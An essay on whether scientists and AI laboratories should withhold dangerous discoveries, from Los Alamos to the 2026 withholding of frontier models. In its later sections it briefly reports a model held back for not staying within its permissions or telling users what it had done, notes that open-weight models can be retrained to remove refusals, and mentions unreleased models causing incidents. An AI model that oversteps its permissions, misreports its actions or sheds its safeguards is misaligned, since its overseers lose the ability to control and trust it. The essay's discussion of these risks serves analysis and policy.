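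At the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance, Robert Oppenheimer explained why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb once Teller and Ulam had found a good design. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and you argue about what to do with it only after it works. He was describing how scientists follow their curiosity, which doesn't show that they are right to. But if enough of them do, each can truthfully say that somebody else would have done the work.

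Another group of scientists stayed on the project but objected to how the government might use the bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but no longer could, because nuclear weapons were so dangerous and science could offer no good defence against them. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before any use against Japan. But Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who advised the government, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Szilard had written a petition against the bombing, but Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating it at Los Alamos, arguing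 that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Wiener's difficulty was the replaceability argument, which holds that abstaining is pointless because someone else will do the same work. It can be set out in five steps:

1. If this scientist refuses, another will do the work.
2. The replacement will do it just as well and just as soon.
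3. So refusing will not change the outcome.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
5. So it is not wrong for this scientist to do the work.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in 1975, in a paper that appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons while agreeing that it would be better if nobody did. Glover noted that a hired killer or a police torturer could use the same excuse, since somebody will always take those jobs. But as a consequentialist, he judged acts by their results, so he could not simply dismiss the argument.

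People often answer the argument that someone else will do the work anyway by asking "What if everyone did that?" Glover thought this reply fails once the scientist's act is fully described. The scientist is proposing only that qualified people take jobs developing chemical weapons when an equally qualified person would otherwise take them. If everyone did that, there would be no more weapons than before.

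Glover preferred to look for results that the argument leaves out. Someone who turns the job down can do useful research that the other applicants might not have chosen to do. A refusal on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job in order to do it badly lies at work every day, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

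Small effects can also build on each other. Glover called this a spiral, giving the examples of a party that loses votes because it looks beaten and a currency that people sell because others are selling it. Refusals to do weapons research could spread in the same way, which gives governments a reason to keep refusals secret. Security officers made Rotblat promise to keep quiet, which removed most of the influence his departure might have had.

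A member of a large project may argue instead that one person's contribution makes no difference. Glover answered this with a story about a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a physicist who was one of thousands at Los Alamos was responsible for a small share of the harm the bomb did.

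Glover admitted that these effects will sometimes be too weak. An obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospect of work might do more good by taking the job. Many people would still object, because they reject step 4 and think that what a person takes part in matters as well as how things turn out. Glover found this view in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, where Solzhenitsyn said that falsehood might rule the world, but not with his help. Glover thought this view could amount to keeping one's hands clean while other people suffer for it. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. Glover thought we might admire a visitor who could not bring himself to shoot, yet still think he had chosen wrongly.

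That objection has little force against Rotblat. Nobody was worse off because he left, so he did not have to choose between his conscience and other people's lives.

An agreed moratorium also raises a question of fairness. Glover saw nothing unfair in staying home on election day when one's party is sure to win, because this makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, replies that unfairness may be wrong even when it burdens nobody. On either view, breaking a moratorium is harder to defend than not voting, because the scientist takes credit that his colleagues gave up.

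### What a delay is worth

The weakest part of the replaceability argument is its claim that someone else would act just as soon. Suppose a chemist finds a cheap way to make a substance that is both a pesticide and a poison. Once the method was public, poisoners would kill 40 more people a year, and better harvests would save 15. If the chemist said nothing, someone else would publish the method after ten years on average.

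The value of silence is the yearly harm minus the yearly benefit, multiplied by the expected delay. Here it is (40 − 15) × 10, or 250 lives saved, even though the discovery is bound to come out. If rivals are so close that silence gains only four months, it saves about eight lives, still a good reason to keep quiet. But if the pesticide would save 60 people a year, ten years of silence would lead to a net loss of 200 lives. The prospect of someone else eventually making the discovery affects how much good or harm silence does, but silence does good only if the yearly harm exceeds the yearly benefit.

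This calculation assumes that the harm continues for as long as people know the method. If the discovery would instead lead to one attack that kills 1,000 people soon after publication, a ten-year delay only postpones the attack, unless people use the time to reduce the harm. If better treatment cuts the expected death toll by 5% each year, the delay saves about 400 people.

Franck and colleagues made a similar argument about the atomic bomb. They expected an arms race to begin in earnest the morning after the first demonstration, but argued that even if the race was inevitable, the United States had every reason to delay it, because other governments would join only reluctantly while they were unsure whether such a bomb worked. Franck's group did not know how much Soviet spies had already reported, but Stalin's response to Hiroshima suggests they were right that governments would join more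 readily once they knew the bomb worked.

### The most optimistic group decides

Scientists often disagree about whether a piece of work would do harm, and the more groups that could publish it, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge the danger and do so. Suppose that ten groups have the same result, which is too dangerous to publish, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. With twenty groups, that chance is 88%.

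Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Even if every group is careful and wants only the common good, the group with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. The winner's curse in auctions is similar. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

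In the general model, each group's estimate is the true value of acting plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, any one group has a 16% chance of thinking the value is positive. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues use *The Progressive* as a historical example because it published information about the hydrogen bomb that several governments had each chosen to keep secret. Another of their examples is Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb. He told nobody at first, but after war broke out he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues write that he thereby set off the British bomb project on his own. This gives him too much credit, because Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working independently of him in Birmingham, wrote the memorandum that led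 the British government to investigate a bomb seriously in 1940.

A group's restraint can matter even though the curse makes it likely that somebody will go ahead, which seems to strengthen the replaceability argument. If one of the ten groups has decided to publish and then changes its mind, there is still a 39% chance that the other nine all hold back.

A group can protect itself against the curse by asking what it would think if it knew that all the others had considered the same question and decided not to act, because its own decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious a group should be in a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common. If only one group is able to act, it should go ahead if it estimates the initiative's value to be above zero. With two groups, each should go ahead only if its estimate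 is above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1, which is as large as a typical error in the estimates.

The groups could also vote. If publication needed six votes out of ten, the chance of a mistaken release in the first example would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. That figure depends heavily on the groups erring independently. Scientists who read the same papers and want the same prizes tend to make the same mistakes, and if all ten always erred together, the risk would be 10% with or without a vote.

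Groups that vote can still wrongly reject a good proposal, and requiring everyone's consent makes this mistake common. If ten groups must all agree to a good proposal and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the proposal fails 65% of the time. Joliot's demand in 1939 that a secrecy agreement cover every laboratory had this weakness.

The paper recommends a principle of conformity, under which each member of a group becomes less willing to act alone until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting. The obvious drawback is that dissidents have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to the paper's own admission that history may not support its principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply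 that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people used to be too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Modern science rewards whoever publishes first, so a scientist today probably needs less encouragement to act alone.

### The case against holding back

Niels Bohr thought secrecy itself was dangerous. At Los Alamos he sometimes talked with Rotblat about the arms race he foresaw between East and West. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before it was ready. He argued that the Soviet Union would learn of it anyway, and would assume the worst if its allies had hidden it. Churchill was hostile, and that September he and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and have Bohr watched. Bohr repeated his case in a 1950 open letter to the United Nations, calling for an "open world"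 in which every country had full access to information about the others.

Events partly supported Bohr's view. Stalin's spies told him much of what the secrecy was meant to hide, and the secrecy gave him good evidence that his allies did not trust him. But his refusal to admit inspectors with wide powers after the war suggests that he would not have accepted the open world Bohr wanted either. Bohr's argument is against withholding, not against every kind of restraint. Countries that could see into each other's laboratories would find it easier to agree on a moratorium, because they could check that nobody was cheating.

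Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, defended free science for a different reason. In the 1940s he campaigned against Bernal's plans to direct research towards social needs. His essay *The Republic of Science* (1962) compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest if everyone can see the whole puzzle and look for the next piece that fits, because nobody at the centre could know enough to tell each person what to do. Polanyi concluded that people can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but cannot shape it.

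Polanyi's argument explains why secrecy is harmful: each hidden finding slows down people whom the person hiding it has never met. The wartime patents that Gross studied are an example. But the argument leaves some room for restraint, because someone who opposes a dangerous line of research wants to stop it rather than shape it, and Polanyi agreed that research can be stopped. His essay is a better objection to broad secrecy than to withholding a single finding.

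Polanyi also doubted that scientists can foresee how people will use their work. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme about practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded six months later. Even an inventor who knows he is making a weapon cannot know who will use it. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* quotes Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle, as saying in old age that he did not worry when people used it for national liberation or defence, but was distressed when it killed peaceful people.

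If scientists cannot predict the uses of their work, holding back may lose benefits without preventing harm. Academics interviewed for *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* feared this, and one said that a researcher exploring new molecules should not be hindered by "potential safety issues way down the line". Some scientists go further and deny that they need to consider the uses of their work at all, a position that *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* calls scientific isolationism.

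Isolationism is hard to defend when the danger is plain. Polanyi and Russell were not nuclear physicists, and Szilard had warned of atomic bombs ten years before their broadcast. *The Idea of Precaution* observes that researchers are often the first people, or the only ones, able to recognise the damage their work could do, so it may go unnoticed if they don't look for it. But a scientist who recognises a danger still has to decide what to do about it. In 2005 the science academies of more than sixty countries endorsed a statement, quoted in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, that scientists should refuse research with "only harmful consequences for humankind". Almost no research meets that description, so the rule doesn't settle the difficult cases.

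The strongest objection to restraint is that it gives less scrupulous rivals an advantage. If a scientist's replacement would do more harm than the scientist, refusing makes things worse. Franck and colleagues named fear of a German bomb as the main reason American scientists had worked on one, and it was a good reason given what those scientists knew in 1942. But the German programme never came close to a bomb, and the American programme continued after this was known. A scientist who joins a project because of a rival should therefore decide in advance what evidence about the rival would justify leaving. Even this may not be enough, since Rotblat wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

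### Bill Joy's proposal

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an article in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robots that might become more intelligent than people. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but he thought small groups could use the new technologies with knowledge alone. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so one mistake could spread. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

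Joy wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and governments to verify that nobody was cheating. He admired the American decision to give up biological weapons, but it is an awkward model because the Soviet Union cheated afterwards. The features that alarmed Joy would also make cheating harder to detect, since a small laboratory is harder to find than a uranium plant.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, agreed about the dangers but opposed giving up whole fields of technology. He argued that this would require something like a totalitarian state and drive the work underground, leaving it to the least responsible people while everyone else lacked the knowledge to build defences. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how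 people use technology, thought Joy had ignored society's influence on technology. They pointed out that genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable until public opposition slowed it.

Their example counts against both Joy's pessimism and the idea that restraint never works. Kurzweil and Joy agreed more than they seemed to, since both would forbid some things. They disagreed mainly about how much to forbid, which depends on whether a technology's dangerous uses can be separated from its useful ones.

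### Changing the order of discoveries

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful version of the inevitability claim. He proposes that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about capabilities, so blocking one route to a weapon does not refute it if another route exists. Bostrom allows that it could be false, for example if some technology is possible but too difficult ever to develop.

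The conjecture gives no dates. It would be true even if a capability arrived a thousand years late, so it doesn't support the claim that a particular weapon is coming soon. It also seems too strong if a lasting world authority could forbid one technology while allowing other research.

Bostrom recommends what he calls differential technological development. Even if people cannot prevent a dangerous technology for ever, they can try to slow it down and speed up the technologies that protect against it. Suppose a method of making new viruses will arrive in ten years and a vaccine that works against them in fifteen. If there is a 2% chance of an attack in each of the five unprotected years, the total risk is about 10%. Slowing the method by two years and bringing the vaccine forward by three would remove that risk, because both would then arrive in twelve years.

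In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applied the idea to AI. He argued that, other things being equal, it would be better if machines far more intelligent than people arrived before advanced nanotechnology, because they could help control its dangers, while nanotechnology would do little to make the machines safe.

This approach gives an individual scientist an answer to the replaceability argument. A chemist who turns down weapons work may not be able to stop it, but can work on an antidote that would otherwise have come later. But the approach requires people to know which technologies are protective, and supporters of risky research usually say their work is protective, as defenders of the bird flu experiments did.

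## Can dangerous AI results and models be withheld?

A language model is a program that produces text. Its weights, often many billions of numbers set during training, hold what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A laboratory can publish a paper about a dangerous model but withhold the weights. It can also let customers use the model over the internet without giving anyone a copy, and can then still refuse some requests.

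### Does publishing help attackers or defenders more?

Publishing a discovery can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge which effect is larger. It considers only security, so a result that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

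How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have learned the same thing without it, by making the discovery themselves or hearing about it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they can use what they read, which takes attention, understanding, money and often knowledge that the paper leaves out. Even defensive research can help them, because attackers can learn from a detector's design how to avoid it.

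Defenders, too, gain only if they lacked the knowledge and can apply it. An effective defence must also be possible and reach the people at risk. A company can change its own website in an afternoon, but a defence that requires millions of people to change their habits may never spread.

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers, of whom 10 could make the discovery alone, 30 could follow a paper, and 60 could do neither. Publishing the paper adds 30 capable attackers. If the researchers also publish an easy-to-use program that 40 of the remaining 60 can run, publication adds 70 in total.

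Different parts of a publication help different people. A new idea is most useful to strong research groups that had not thought of it. Working code is most useful to weaker groups, because strong groups could write their own after reading the paper. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

Researchers often say that their paper does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore this argument when deciding whether to publish and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

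Five laboratories that all have the same dangerous result illustrate their reason. If each expects the others to publish, all five publish and their predictions come true, whereas they would all have kept the result secret if each had expected the others to do so. Unlike the chemist in Glover's example, the laboratories can therefore bring about a publication that none of them wanted.

Researchers can use the rule to decide which policy to support, but not to predict what their rivals will do. If one of the five laboratories is certain to publish, the other four lose credit by staying silent, and the result becomes public anyway. Joliot faced this problem in 1939. The rule is much easier to follow when a field has a way to hold everyone to it, as American physicists did through their journals in 1940.

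### A software flaw and a master key

Software flaws are the standard case for disclosure. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs on a million computers. Two criminal gangs already know about it, and 200 more would learn of it from publication. The researcher warns the maker privately. Three weeks later the maker releases a patch, which automatic updates install on 95% of the computers, and the researcher then publishes. The 200 new gangs can attack the 50,000 unpatched computers, but the original two can no longer attack the other 950,000.

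These numbers are invented, but Shevlane and Dafoe think real software flaws have the features that make disclosure work. Attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw on their own, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and is easy to distribute.

Locks are different because their flaws can be hard to fix. Many offices, hotels and apartment buildings have locks that let each tenant's key open one door and a master key open them all. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key from any single ordinary key. He acknowledged that the only simple and fully effective defence was to give up master keys. If a million buildings used such locks and 200 new burglars read the paper, each owner would have to pay a locksmith and lose a useful system to be safe. Most would probably do nothing, so the burglars could use the method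 for years. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such flaws was normal.

The same reasoning applies to much worse threats. Publishing how to make a new virus does little for defence if nobody can develop a vaccine in time. Shevlane and Dafoe also imagine a scientist publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. This would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, without helping either country protect its own.

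They think AI misuse often resembles the lock more than the software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software patch can change that habit. A detector might help, but someone would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help people detect such news. When the team removed the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to learn from.

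Some people reply that hostile governments can do their own AI research, so they gain little from published papers. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that this considers only the most capable attackers. Many others have less talent and computing power. Large technology companies, which have to defend against much of the misuse, may gain less from publication than these weaker attackers do, because they are among the groups most likely to make the discoveries themselves.

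Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They reason from general features of the field and a few examples, and do not measure how often people have misused published results. Their conclusion depends on the kind of misuse. By 2026 the AI ability that companies guarded most visibly was finding and exploiting software flaws. Because defenders can patch these flaws, giving them a head start would be better than permanent secrecy under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

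### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 in February 2019 started the debate that Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the larger ones, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

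Critics used the same analogy to argue for immediate release. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said that they were dangerous and should therefore be open, because researchers needed the tools to prepare defences. Others thought that OpenAI wanted publicity. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the prominent researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way of creating hype.

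Before OpenAI released the full model, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and published their own version. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same, which would make partial publication pointless. Gokaslan also complained that OpenAI was waiting several months, while people who find software flaws often wait only about one.

The students used OpenAI's paper to copy the model, so they were in the middle range that publication helps most. Their success is good evidence that withholding the weights achieves little when the method is public and training is cheap, but it doesn't show how long they would have needed without the paper. The comparison with software was also weaker than it looked, because developers can patch a program in a month, while the public needs longer to learn to recognise fake text.

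OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 may not have been dangerous enough to test whether withholding a model prevents harm. There was still a case for withholding it. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon may want to develop publication rules before they are needed. By 2019, Google already had a general rule of reviewing research for possible abuse before sharing it. It considered the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work was, and what could reduce the danger.

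### From missing weights to missing methods

Companies later began to withhold much more than weights. When OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could no longer copy a leading model by following its paper, as the Brown students had. They also could not easily tell how much OpenAI had withheld for safety, since leaving out the method could protect its profits too.

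Reasoning models soon became a test of how well this worked. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. It also said o1 improved with more training and more time to think. But it did not publish the details, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

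The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model in November. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, ending OpenAI's public lead after a little over four months.

DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics early in 2024, before o1 showed that the approach was worth a large effort. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on the answers of OpenAI's models. If that is true, selling access to a model can help a rival copy it, even if the rival never sees the weights. DeepSeek was a very capable group and needed four months after a public demonstration. It might have needed longer if OpenAI had kept o1 entirely secret.

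DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model. Groups with much less money could then copy parts of the work. Within days, researchers in Berkeley reported reproducing the basic effect, for about $30 of computing, in a small model that played a number game.

The four kinds of knowledge in the example of the radar-proof paint have rough counterparts in AI.

| What the laboratory withholds | Whom this hinders most | How others can get round it |
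|---|---|---|
| Weights | People who cannot afford to train such a model | Steal them, or train a copy |
| Methods | Groups with enough computers but without the key ideas | Hire people who know them, or experiment |
| Data | Groups that know the method but have poor material to train on | Collect similar data, or train on the model's answers |
| Proof of possibility | Groups that have not yet decided to try | See the product or its results |

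Withholding a model's weights is a more serious obstacle now than it was in 2019. Two students with some donated computing could train a model like GPT-2, but only a few organisations can pay to train a frontier model. Everyone else would gain most from getting the weights. Rival laboratories can afford the training, so the methods and the proof that a model is possible matter more to them than the weights.

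### How long does the lead last?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot take it back, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. Once an open-weight model matches the best closed models, keeping the closed models' weights private offers little further protection. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a useful measure of lead time.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated this gap at about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated it at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Either gap is far shorter than the American lead with the atomic bomb.

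A four-month delay may still be useful. Suppose a closed model can find many serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access repair 30% of the remaining flaws each month. About 24% of the flaws (0.7^4) remain after four months, and about 8% after seven. If nobody can repair the weakness, as with a virus that has no vaccine, the delay only postpones the danger.

Both figures depend on tests, and a model can match another on tests without being as useful for a long attack. Comparing release dates also leaves out the time a company uses a model privately before releasing it. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August, the releases are four months apart, but the company's lead was seven months.

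The gap also shows only how fast others catch up under present conditions, when leading companies sell access to their models and rivals can study the answers. A model whose existence was secret might keep its lead longer. The lead over secretive rivals could be shorter, since they might have an equally good model they haven't released. The gap could also change suddenly if the few companies that publish strong open-weight models stopped.

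### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software first. This was much like the practice of warning a program's maker before publishing a flaw. But by announcing the model, Anthropic also let every other laboratory know that such a model was possible.

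OpenAI sold its most capable model more widely but withheld some of its abilities. On 1 September 2026 it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of two thresholds in its safety rules. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI trained the public version of Astra to refuse advanced cyber requests and gave the full abilities only to a small group of testers.

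This kind of withholding lets ordinary customers use the model for other work, but it depends on safeguards that hostile users will try to defeat. It also depends on OpenAI keeping the weights secure, because someone who stole them could run the model without OpenAI's monitoring.

By late October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. Terra kept Astra's protections. OpenAI claimed that Terra matched Astra on one test of professional work at a tenth of the price per token (a small chunk of text). Within two months of naming its first Critical model, OpenAI was selling another at a price low enough that it recommended the model for processing invoices. A rival might take longer because OpenAI had Astra to learn from, but a lower cost usually lets more groups afford to build such a model.

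OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said in late September that the model was not good enough at staying within its permissions or telling users what it had done. The danger came from the model's own behaviour as well as from possible misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe briefly considered such cases and pointed out that the remedy is also different, because the developer can delay release until the product works properly. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

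Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and that Anthropic was about to go public. Holding back a flagship model in these conditions shows that a company can accept some commercial loss for safety, at least for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the repair took years.

Some employees at AI companies think dangerous models may be withheld. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Some of them wanted to stop training new models altogether.

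Keeping a model internal protects against customers who would misuse it, but not against the model itself or the company that owns it. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the year's worst incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use would also give a few companies sole use of the most powerful systems, the concentration of power that Whittlestone and Ovadya warned about in 2019. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when this cost it money.

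### Publishing results from a secret model

A laboratory can also keep a model secret but publish what it discovers. OpenAI did this several times in 2026. During testing, an unreleased model disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI published the disproof in May. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported ten more results on open problems.

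On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow, with a 166-page proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that human mathematicians, including Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were already close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a leading mathematician, said everyone had agreed that this would be the next of the great prize problems to be solved. The result therefore fits the pattern of important, well-defined problems attracting several groups at once, and it doesn't show that OpenAI found something others could not have.

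On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, some with several papers or alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's commercial products. OpenAI also released computer-checkable versions of many proofs, along with summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

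An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had recommended publishing such work promptly, disclosing the model, prompts and computing used, and not turning the results into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed some of this advice, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

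While OpenAI withholds its model, outsiders can check the model's proofs, many of them by computer, but not the company's claim that a single AI agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work. A company could exaggerate what its secret model can do, and rivals might then hurry to match an ability that does not exist.

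Even if OpenAI never releases the model, rivals now know from the manuscripts that a model can produce hundreds of new results, each with a modest amount of computing. They don't know how to build such a model, but they have a strong reason to spend money trying. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that is more than 150 years old.

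AI may also make it harder to protect early-stage ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in September that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas, which would do lasting damage to the field.

Tao was worried about credit, but his observation also matters for dangerous discoveries. If a company can put thousands of AI agents onto a problem overnight, a rumour of a discovery could sharply raise the chance that someone else soon finds the same idea. Mathematics is an extreme case because a proof needs no laboratory. Someone who worked out how to make a new virus would still need materials and practical skill, so finding the idea sooner would remove only part of the delay in making it.

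Unlike the bird flu papers, most of these proofs pose no obvious danger. But a model that can solve hard mathematical problems may also be good at problems with military uses, such as breaking ciphers. A company would then have to decide whether to publish a result that its model found almost by accident.

### Could US law make AI research secret?

These companies all chose what to withhold. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether the American government could make that choice for them. It supports controls on dangerous AI and cites the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons as a precedent. It also points out that no private group is publicly known to have a nuclear weapon. That is weak evidence that secrecy works, because such a group would also need plutonium or enriched uranium, which is much harder to obtain than a design.

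Congress would probably have to pass a new law, since courts are unwilling to let government agencies claim such wide powers on their own. The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a bigger obstacle. An order forbidding someone to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, although the documents were classified. To win such a case, the government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Stamping a research paper "secret" would therefore not be enough to block publication by an author who had never agreed to secrecy.

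The judge in the *Progressive* case granted such an order, but other courts do not have to follow him. The government in that case could also point to the destruction hydrogen bombs cause. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The attacks that AI agents carried out in 2026 give the government better evidence of danger, but it would still have to connect the damage to a particular paper. That would be difficult if the paper described a general improvement in training methods, which might have many harmless uses.

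A further question is whether computer code counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules treated such software as a weapon and required a licence, so he sued. The courts that heard his case held that source code, which programmers write and read, can be protected speech. The appeal court did not extend this to object code, which only machines read. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

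Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers discuss them with each other and teach them in universities. It probably does not protect the weights, which are more like object code because people don't use billions of numbers to explain ideas to each other. They also think courts might give less protection to research in a company than in a university.

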